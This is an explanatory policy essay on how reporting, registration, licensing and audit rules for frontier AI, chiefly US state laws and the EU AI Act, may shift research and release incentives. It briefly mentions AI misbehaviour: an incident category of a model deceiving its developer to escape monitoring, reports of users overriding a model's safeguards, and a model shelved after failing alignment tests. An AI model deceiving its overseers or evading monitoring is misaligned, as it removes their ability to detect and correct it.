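# Whether AI rules neutral to capability development still shift research and deployment incentives

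## How a rule that ignores capability can still change what developers do

A capability-neutral rule for artificial intelligence (AI) neither caps nor rewards capability. It requires companies that build AI systems to report, register, obtain a licence or undergo an audit, whatever their systems can do. A developer that complies may still build as powerful a system as it can. Such rules are sometimes harmless to research, but they can also change what developers do. A developer weighs costs, risks and competitors' likely moves when deciding how much to spend on research, how large a model to train and what to release. A rule can change those costs, risks or moves without mentioning capability.

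The forms differ mostly in how much they demand. Reporting means telling a government or the public about a system, or about something that has gone wrong with it. California's law on the most advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, according to the summary that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave when endorsing the bill. Registration puts a developer or its model on an official list. New York's RAISE Act requires registration, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) says this helps the authorities identify developers but not the systems they run internally.

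A licence goes further, because the activity is illegal without one. *AI Model Registries* (2024), which proposes official lists of models, makes this distinction. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 bill by the US senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would require "dominant" platforms, including companies offering generative AI, to have a licence to operate. The bill defines dominance as having monthly users and annual sales above set minimums, so the requirement would depend on a company's size and not on how capable its models are.

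A cap on training, by contrast, would forbid anyone to train a model beyond some size, and a ban forbids a kind of system. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their September 2026 bill in the US Congress, defines the forbidden system as one that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A registration or testing rule is not neutral either if it depends on what a model can do. Guha and colleagues list proposals for registering AI models, and one possible trigger is a score of at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance test. *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, published by TechCentral, describes a plan that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, put forward in mid-2026. A standards body would test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, and developers would eventually need a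 pass before deploying them in the United States.

Thresholds blur the definition of a neutral rule a little. A threshold is the size, revenue or computing level above which a duty applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that AI rules have mostly set theirs by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A reporting duty that begins at a certain level of compute still counts as neutral, because it depends on an input rather than on what the model can do. But more compute generally produces a more capable model, and the duty gives a developer at least one reason to stay below the threshold. In terms economists use for farm payments, a payment or duty is decoupled if its size does not depend on what the recipient currently produces, and partly decoupled if that holds except at some point, such as a size threshold or an eligibility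 condition.

Reading a statute can show whether it is neutral in legal form, but showing that it is neutral in effect requires evidence about behaviour. In *Farm Program Effects on Agricultural Production*, Westcott and Young explain that a fixed payment has no direct effect on production, because it leaves the return on each extra unit of output unchanged, but can still have indirect effects. They cite a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which found it "difficult to contend that any policy measure can be entirely production or trade neutral". That finding alone doesn't show that the effects are large enough to matter, and Westcott and Young expected them to be small. At the other extreme, Guha and colleagues argue that a disclosure duty can be so expensive to meet that it effectively bans everyone who cannot afford to comply. The useful questions are therefore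 how large the effect is and how it comes about.

### Four channels

In the wealth channel, fees and compliance staff use up money that a firm could have spent on research. This matters less for a company that can raise capital freely, because it will pay the fee and still fund every project that looks worth its cost. Some AI developers have plenty of cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. A university laboratory or a young start-up has far less money, so the same fee can reduce the research it does.

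Through the risk channel, a rule changes how uncertain a firm's returns are, or how much risk the firm will bear. A licence that an agency can refuse or withdraw makes the return on a large training run less certain, while a predictable duty could make it more certain. Anthropic said in its prospectus that fast-changing AI laws create uncertainty about development, deployment and commercial use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Mondaq's *License To Model* recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals, citing reports that users could override the safeguards on the company's new Fable 5 model. That order was not a neutral rule, but it is a vivid recent case of regulatory risk. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that reactive regulation of this kind has a "chilling effect"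 on research. The size of the effect remains a guess, because his view is one analyst's opinion and companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus.

The compliance channel consists of the staff and time needed to obey a rule, and the delay this causes. Guha and colleagues argue that if a disclosure law demands a lot of manual work for each release, developers will update their models more slowly, and faults will last longer because updates often repair them. They also say that a duty that in practice requires developers to explain their models' behaviour could push them towards less accurate models that are easier to explain. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems or never start them, cites evidence that record-keeping duties, including those in European data protection law, can dissuade practitioners from building systems that record protected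 data. It also discusses "regulatory flight", in which organisations choose not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules.

A rule works through the information channel when rivals, investors or the public learn what a developer must disclose. If a report reveals a useful training method, competitors can copy it, so developers gain less from finding the next one. Guha and colleagues note that scholars think the US Freedom of Information Act has become largely a means of legal corporate espionage, although Congress meant it to serve public transparency. They also cite a study which found that compulsory price disclosure weakened competition among petrol stations by making it easier for operators to coordinate. Publicity can also benefit a developer. Hassabis expects laboratories to want the "frontier" label that would come with his testing scheme, because it signals that they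 matter. If reports stay confidential within an agency, most of these effects do not arise, however much the reports cost to write.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends an amount x on research and earns 40√x from it. The square root stands for diminishing returns: four times the research brings in only twice the earnings. Its profit is

40√x − x.

At any level x, one more unit of research brings in about 20/√x and costs 1. The developer therefore adds research until 20/√x falls to 1, at x = 400. It then earns 800 and pays 400, for a profit of 400.

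Now a government introduces a registration that costs 10 however much research the developer does, which makes it a fixed cost. The next unit of research still brings in 20/√x and still costs 1, so the best choice is still x = 400, and the developer ends up with 390 instead of 400. Here a fixed cost can change only whether the developer is in the business, and only if it exceeds 400.

Unlike a flat fee, a marginal cost, the cost of doing one more unit, changes how much research the developer does. Suppose the developer must document every experiment, at a cost of 0.1 per unit of research. Each unit now costs 1.1, so the developer stops where 20/√x = 1.1, and x falls from 400 to about 331. Research drops by roughly 17 per cent, although the developer pays only about 33 for the documentation. A flat fee of 33 would have left research at 400. The total cost of a duty is therefore a poor guide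 to its effect, and estimates of "the compliance burden" that give one sum per firm omit the marginal cost, which matters most for research.

The result for the fixed cost assumes that the developer can find the money. If it wants to do 400 units of research but has only 350 to spend in total, it can afford 350 units and spends everything on them. A registration fee of 10 then comes straight out of research, and x falls from 350 to 340. Through this wealth channel, a flat fee can reduce one developer's research while leaving another's unchanged, even if the two differ only in their budgets.

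The richest AI companies may be shorter of computing capacity than of money. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic describes itself as "compute-constrained", with more customer demand than it can serve, and at least $5.9 billion of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. A fee in dollars would affect such a company about as much as the registration fee affected the unconstrained developer. A duty that ties up chips, such as a long series of tests required before each report, looks more like the case with the limited budget. It would take capacity from either research or paying customers, and the company could not quickly replace that capacity, since it bought what it uses today 12 to 18 months ago.

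A threshold gives developers a new reason to limit x. Suppose a duty applies only above x = 380. Without the duty, the developer with plenty of money would make a profit of 400 at x = 400 and 399.74 at x = 380. Stopping at 380 loses it only about 0.26, so it would stop there to avoid a duty that costs even 1. If the threshold were 100, stopping there would leave a profit of 300, so the duty would have to cost more than 100 before the developer preferred to stop.

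The general expression for the profit lost by stopping at a threshold T below 400 is (20 − √T)², which gives these values:

| Threshold | Research given up | Profit given up |
|---|---|---|
| 380 | 20 | 0.26 |
| 300 | 100 | 7.2 |
| 200 | 200 | 34 |
| 100 | 300 | 100 |

A threshold matters more when it is close to the developer's preferred size, because the last units of research add little profit. At 380 the next unit costs 1 and brings in 1.03, compared with 2 at 100. A developer therefore loses little by stopping slightly short of its preferred size, and will do so to avoid even a fairly small duty. The cost of 10, which had no effect as a flat fee, now makes the developer stop at any threshold between about 284 and 400. A threshold of 300 reduces research by a quarter, which is more than the documentation duty did. If many developers resemble this one, an unusual number of them will settle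 just below the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also points out that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds divide firms sharply. It mentions SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that set its threshold at a training cost of $100 million. By the example's logic, that threshold would have mattered most to a developer planning to spend $105 million and very little to one planning to spend $1 billion.

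The numbers are invented, and only part of the result holds if they change. Any smooth profit curve is nearly flat at its peak, so a small retreat from the peak always costs little profit, but how far a developer would retreat depends entirely on the curve. The example also leaves out rivals, uncertainty and time. If customers flock to whichever model is slightly better, a developer that stops 5 per cent short could lose most of its sales, and it would accept a substantial duty to avoid that. The developer in the example knows exactly what its research will earn, so the risk channel has no effect. Earnings arrive at once, so a rule that delays a release by three months costs the developer nothing, though in a fast-moving market the delay might be the rule's largest cost.

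### How much research, by whom, when and in what form

A rule can change who does research while leaving the total almost unchanged. If a small developer earning 6√x operates alongside the large one, which earns 40√x, the small developer chooses x = 9 and makes a profit of 9. The registration fee of 10 exceeds that profit, so one of the two developers closes, but total research falls only from 409 to 400, about 2 per cent. If the small developer's customers move to the large one, the large one may do enough extra research to make up the loss.

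People often worry that neutral AI rules will burden small organisations more than large ones. Guha and colleagues expect disclosure duties to favour incumbents with ample resources, and they offer modest evidence from the US government. When an executive order required federal agencies to list their uses of AI, large agencies complied more easily, while smaller ones struggled. Because agencies do not compete for customers, this shows that the burden is uneven, but not that it makes anyone leave the field. Lawmakers could subsidise compliance costs for smaller organisations, as Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They could also exempt organisations below a size threshold, but that would give growing firms a reason to stay below it.

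A rule may also change when developers release models. *AI Model Registries* judged that combining an early registry with licensing would probably slow the public release of models. Under the Hassabis plan, developers would at first share a model voluntarily up to 30 days before release. A month's wait need not reduce research, but it affects a company that releases models every few weeks more than one that releases them once a year. Developers could also rush out a model before a new duty takes effect, and the number of models released the following year would then fall partly because some had come out early.

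A rule can also affect whether a developer releases a model to the public or uses it only inside the company. AI law tends to impose duties at release, a habit Kwon and Casper trace to product regulation, where duties begin when a product enters the market. On their reading, the enforcement provisions of the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in September 2025, apply only to systems released outside the company. Such a duty raises the cost of release but not of internal use. A developer gives up little by keeping a model in-house if the model can write the company's code and help design its successor, and both uses are already common among the leading developers. A release-based duty could therefore leave research spending unchanged, or even raise it, while the public gets fewer models and gets them later.

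Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for deploying a model widely and for developing one. They noted that a company might never deploy a model widely and instead use it to produce intellectual property for sale. A development licence would cover that company too. It would also apply to research directly, whereas a deployment licence affects research only by changing what the developer expects to earn from release.

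## Reporting and audit laws for frontier developers in the United States

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 created the first US reporting duty for very large AI models. A company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the federal government about the training, how it protected the model from theft and the results of its safety tests. The duty applied to development, whether or not the company ever released the model. It gave officials information but no power to refuse a model. President Trump rescinded the order fifteen months later, in January 2025, which left little chance to observe any effect on research. Three states have since written the 10^26 threshold into their own laws.

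California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with SB 315, which adds a yearly outside audit. The same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will run their most advanced models in those states as well as elsewhere in the country.

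New York's amendments also made the RAISE Act capability-neutral. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the 2025 bill would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, a ban that depends on what a model can do. The amended Act has no such ban, and all three states now let developers decide what to train and release.

### Who has to comply

Each law has two thresholds. One defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. On a plain reading, the California and New York laws count only computing power that the developer itself uses or intends to use, so a start-up that lightly adapts somebody else's huge model would not qualify.

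A *large* frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the demanding duties apply only to these companies. A frontier developer with lower revenue must still publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report serious incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, the clauses that set fines for breaking these duties name only large frontier developers.

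New York's bill originally applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training frontier models, according to a summary by the law firm Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Unlike this spending threshold, a revenue threshold gives a developer no direct reason to train less, because its sales last year do not depend on how much it trains this year.

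Revenue is a poor measure of resources, though. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but almost no sales counts as small. Unless it belongs to a larger group, a laboratory that keeps its best models for its own use might also count as small, and so not have to tell the state about the risks of that use.

### What the laws require, and from when

The main document these laws require is a frontier AI framework, in which a large developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The developer must publish the framework, follow it and review it every year. The laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human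 oversight, or evades human control.

The table below compares the duties of large developers as set out in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
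| Published framework | Yes | Yes, in more detail | From 1 January 2028 |
| Public report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
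| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Filing with the state and a share of its costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 does not specify a start date, so the one in the table comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and keeps a comparison of these laws. Summaries by law firms differ from the statutes in a few places. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives 2028 as the start date for transparency reports in Illinois, but the statute applies that date only to the framework and the audit, so reports on new models are due from 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives $1 million as the cap on each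 fine in New York, but the cap is $3 million for a repeated violation.

Only very serious events count as incidents, so most developers would have nothing to report in most years. Three of the four kinds involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. From 2027, a company that operates nationally and has an incident to report will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline, since one event would trigger all three laws.

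In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. The requirement works more like registration than a licence, because neither law sets a safety standard that a company must meet before it can file. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

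The Illinois audit looks more demanding but is procedural, as METR reads the law. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote and published what the law requires and kept to its own framework, without judging whether the models are safe. Each year a large developer must hire an auditor who has experience in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the company. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the findings. A procedural audit should cost about as much for a weak model as for a powerful one.

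The framework must describe the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's abilities potentially catastrophic, and the precautions it takes in response. Developers choose both, but they must follow the framework once they publish it. A model that crosses one of these thresholds therefore brings extra duties that a weaker model doesn't, so the laws are only partly independent of capability. The arrangement also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less, because a commitment to "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than a commitment to run a specific test before every release.

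### What compliance might cost

The maximum fines are small relative to the revenue and spending of the companies that could face them. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the $500 million revenue threshold, and a $3 million fine is 0.6 per cent. A $1 million fine is also 1 per cent of the $100 million training-cost threshold in the vetoed SB 1047. The fine is even smaller relative to the spending of the largest developers. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, or about $2 million an hour, so a $1 million fine would equal about half an hour of its computing.

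These fines apply per violation, so a company that ignored several duties could owe several of them. Their size still limits how much the laws can change the behaviour of a company that cares only about money. Such a company would not spend $5 million to avoid a $1 million fine, and if it put its chance of being caught at one in five, the expected fine would be only $200,000. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general. A developer that spends more on compliance than the fines it expects is probably protecting its reputation, or would have done the work anyway.

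Much of the work these laws require predates them. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already been publishing frontier AI frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently. A developer can also meet the duty to report on a new model with a system card, which companies commonly publish at release to describe a model's abilities and tests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by a Washington think tank, concludes that the stricter proposals failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. For an established developer, the laws add only the work it was not already doing.

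That difference is hard to estimate in dollars. The statutes set exact fines but do not estimate compliance costs, and without company records of staff time any figure is partly a guess. If ten employees worked full-time on compliance at $400,000 a year each, and the audit cost another $1 million a year, the total would be $5 million a year. That would be 1 per cent of revenue for a developer at the threshold, but less than 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's annual compute spending at its recent rate. The contrast between the two companies would remain even if the guess were doubled or halved.

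What the cost varies with matters more for research. The framework, audit and filing cost roughly the same however many experiments a developer runs, so for a company with enough money they resemble the flat registration fee in the worked example, which left research unchanged. New York and Illinois also charge large developers pro rata shares of the state's cost of running the law. This is another fixed cost if the states divide the bill equally, or a very small tax on sales if they divide it by revenue, and neither method charges developers for an extra unit of training.

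New York's compliance cost is the least predictable because the state's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the Act, may adopt further reporting and publication requirements. Developers therefore cannot know what their duties will be in 2029, and this uncertainty affects their incentives through the risk channel.

### The burden on small developers

R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed transparency reports under SB 53 could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and impose heavy compliance burdens. If compliance costs are mostly fixed, they should burden companies with little revenue the most, as Guha and colleagues expect of disclosure duties in general.

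The thresholds answer much of this objection. A company that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations has no duties under these laws, and a frontier developer below $500 million in revenue has only the light ones. New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian organisation usually wary of regulation, argues that the narrow scope leaves room for experimentation. Developers may also redact trade secrets from what they publish, provided they describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years.

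The objection still applies to companies that have only just crossed the revenue line, which must take on the framework, the quarterly summaries and eventually the audit with a fraction of the leading developers' income. They seem unlikely to limit their sales to avoid these requirements, although French firms do limit their headcount at a 50-employee threshold. A young AI company usually needs growth to attract investors, and one that doubles its sales every year would have to give up most of that growth to stay below $500 million for long.

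The training threshold could matter more for a large software firm with billions in revenue whose biggest model so far took slightly less than 10^26 operations. One larger training run would make it a large frontier developer, subject to the whole set of duties. If the extra training promises only a small improvement, the firm may well decide to stay below the threshold. The threshold would matter less to a start-up with the same model, which would face only the light duties after crossing it, and to the leading developers, which crossed it some time ago.

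### Duties that fall due at release

Developers must publish the report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" its deployment. Deployment means making the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. It excludes use inside the company and access given to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model. Unlike the federal duty of 2023, which began with training, this one requires more compliance work for releasing a model than for keeping it in-house.

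For most commercial models, the cost of reporting is too small to change whether the developer releases them. If a new model would raise sales by a tenth at a company with revenue of $500 million, releasing it is worth about $50 million a year. A report that takes a few employees a month to write costs perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars. That cost matters more when release earns little. A frontier developer that gives a model away for anyone to download gets no direct income from it, and a specialised model may have only a handful of customers. If the laws keep any models private, these are the most likely ones.

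Delaying a release could cost more than writing the report. In the same example, each day's delay costs about $137,000 in sales, or 100 times as much at a company with revenue of $50 billion. However, the three laws impose no waiting period and do not require an official to approve the report. A company loses time only if the model is ready before the paperwork is, and it can avoid that by rushing the paperwork, so time pressure affects the quality of the report before it affects the release date. Safety staff may spend the last weeks before a launch completing documents instead of testing the model.

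Developers might also release fewer, larger updates, because each new model or "substantially modified" version needs its own report. But a large developer's framework has to explain how the company decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. Setting a high threshold is an easier way to reduce reporting, and it lets the company keep updating its model frequently.

The release report is public, while what a developer tells the state about internal use is confidential and exempt from public-records laws. Rivals can learn from a release report what a new model can do and how the developer tested it. This gives a company that values secrecy another reason to delay release, even if the two kinds of report take equal effort. The size of this effect depends on how much the report reveals beyond what rivals could learn by using the model, which may be very little for a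 widely available product.

All three states regulate internal use to some extent. A developer's framework must cover how it reviews risks when deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper find several gaps in the versions of the California and New York laws they studied. Neither law defines "extensively", the state receives summaries but not the underlying test data, and no one independently checks the summaries. In-house models can also change continuously, without the fixed versions that customers expect, and neither law specifies which changes require a new disclosure between reports.

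Even so, a quarterly summary has an advantage over a report at release. It is due on a fixed date, so a developer can't delay it by delaying a launch, and no launch has to wait for it. If the public reports were also due on fixed dates and covered models used inside the company as well as those on sale, releasing a model would add almost no paperwork. Developers that release models every few weeks could describe several in one report.

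Reports every three months may come too late. A model put into use the day after one report could run for three months before the next. The previous report remains a fair guide while each model is only slightly more capable than the last, but it would be a bad one if AI began to speed up its own development. Lawmakers could shorten the interval, or require an early report when a company's internal models become far more capable than its public ones. They could also let developers publish within a month of release. That would ease the rush to publish by release, but the requirement would still cover only models that leave the company.

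In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of deadline in a blueprint for federal law. Khan (2026) examines the plan in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The government would evaluate models before release but could not block them, and the developer could go ahead once a set period had passed. This limits the delay, but release would still carry a greater burden than internal use.

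### What has happened since January 2026

California's SB 53 has applied for eleven months, but the first official evidence about it is not due until 2027. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. New York's first report is due from 2028, and Illinois's by 2029.

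*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (November 2026), treats SB 53 mainly as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It says California is still at the beginning of implementation and has choices to make about which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. It also notes that AI made striking advances in mathematics and coding in the year after the law passed. These advances make it very unlikely that the law slowed progress drastically, but they can't exclude a small slowdown, because nobody knows how the year would have gone without the law.

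A month earlier, John Bailey had called mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. That is a judgement about how to design a law, and it is still unclear what developers did differently because of SB 53.

Whether these laws shift research and deployment incentives will be difficult to determine even with more data. The leading developers all came under California's law at the same time, so there is no unaffected group among them for comparison. A company could not escape New York's Act by moving a laboratory out of California, because the Act covers models that operate even partly in New York. Researchers could compare frontier developers just above and just below the revenue threshold, but there may be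 only a few such companies. If companies disclosed when they finish their models, researchers could also examine whether the delay before release has grown since January 2026.

Some releases have been delayed, and companies attribute the delays to their own standards. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

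SB 53 did not require that delay. The law sets no standard that a model must meet before release, and California could not have stopped OpenAI from releasing the model with a report that described its failings. Counting the missing release as a burden of regulation would therefore be a mistake. The law may still have played a minor part, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework, including any internal standard written into it, risks a fine of up to $1 million. But a fine of that size is a weak explanation for holding back a flagship product, and a company's worry about harm, lawsuits or its reputation is a much stronger one.

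Government can cause delays more directly, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of a new model. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes federal restrictions on particular models as de facto licensing and wants courts to be able to review them. A study that only counted late or withdrawn models in 2026 would combine those affected by such orders with those the companies themselves chose to delay or withdraw, and could wrongly attribute both to reporting laws.

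### Federal plans and the White House accord

The state laws may not last in their present form. President Trump created a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that are not "minimally burdensome" (Brennen, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026). In Congress, a draft of the Great American AI Act would override some state laws on AI development for three years but leave much of the state legislation intact (Mondaq, *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI*, 2026). The draft would also apply the states' general approach to frontier models nationwide. A developer preparing for the Illinois audit in 2028 therefore can't be sure whether the duty will survive, or whether the state or federal version will apply.

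On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

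Under the accord, the six signatories will take on much of the Illinois law's expense a year early, so the law will add less when its audit requirement begins. The accord's audit may not replace the one Illinois requires, however. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal standard instead of its own only if a federal law, regulation or guidance document requires audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the state's Act. A voluntary promise probably doesn't meet that condition, so a developer could end up paying for two audits with different standards. Large developers outside the accord have until 2028 to hire an auditor. By then the six signatories will have had a year's practice with audits, and their auditors will already know how a frontier developer works.

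## Documentation duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places documentation duties on far more developers than the US state laws do. The duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. They have no revenue threshold and cover developers anywhere in the world that offer such a model in the EU.

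### What developers must document

The legal text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, sets out four duties. A developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, based on an official template.

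Most of the documentation cost is fixed for each model, because a developer that runs twice as many experiments before settling on a model still writes one set of documents. The copyright policy can affect research directly, even if it costs little to write, because a developer that respects opt-outs has less data to train on.

The Act places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses it. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the US state laws. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of free and open-source models, which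 anyone may use, modify and pass on, have fewer duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
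| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

These duties apply only when a developer places its model on the EU market, but the Commission interprets that phrase to include internal use that is essential to a service the company sells or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer therefore has less to gain by keeping a model in-house than it does under the American requirements for release reports.

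The duties on general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older ones comply. A regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left these duties unchanged but postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for most such uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

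### Fines and enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 101 of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A company that cares only about money could ignore the Californian fine but not the European one. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with sales of €5 million could in theory be fined three times its annual sales, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

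The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Losing the European market could cost more than a fine, so this power makes the return on a large model less certain. The size of the effect depends on how readily the Commission uses the power. For now, it describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice, and most developers of the most advanced models have signed a voluntary code of practice that they can use to show compliance.

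Formal enforcement began within a month. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and reports that some requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

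The Act has at least changed what companies publish. AIAL, an Irish research group, found 39 summaries of training data by early August and thought about 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It gave most of the summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which version they used, and none listed the websites they had crawled themselves. Rivals can learn little from such summaries, so the information channel is weak. It would be stronger if the Commission insisted on more detail.

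### Where size and licence affect the duties

The Act is only partly neutral to capability development, because a developer's choices about model size and licence affect its duties. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is indicative, so a narrow model above it may fall outside the definition and a versatile model below it may fall inside. Companies that adapt someone else's model usually take on no duties, because the guidelines count them as developers of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

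The Act's extra duties for models with systemic risk depart from neutrality in a different way, because they depend on capability. A model legally has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that they do. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model lacks such capabilities, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also impose them on a highly capable model below the threshold. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore have different duties because one is more capable.

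This weakens the incentive to stop just below 10^25. In the worked example, a developer that stopped short was certain to avoid the duty. Under the Act, it would give up some performance and might still face the duties if its model turned out to be among the best. A developer with a mediocre model slightly above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption, so it has less reason to avoid crossing it. The threshold probably matters most to a company with an average model, a small compliance staff and little to gain from extra training.

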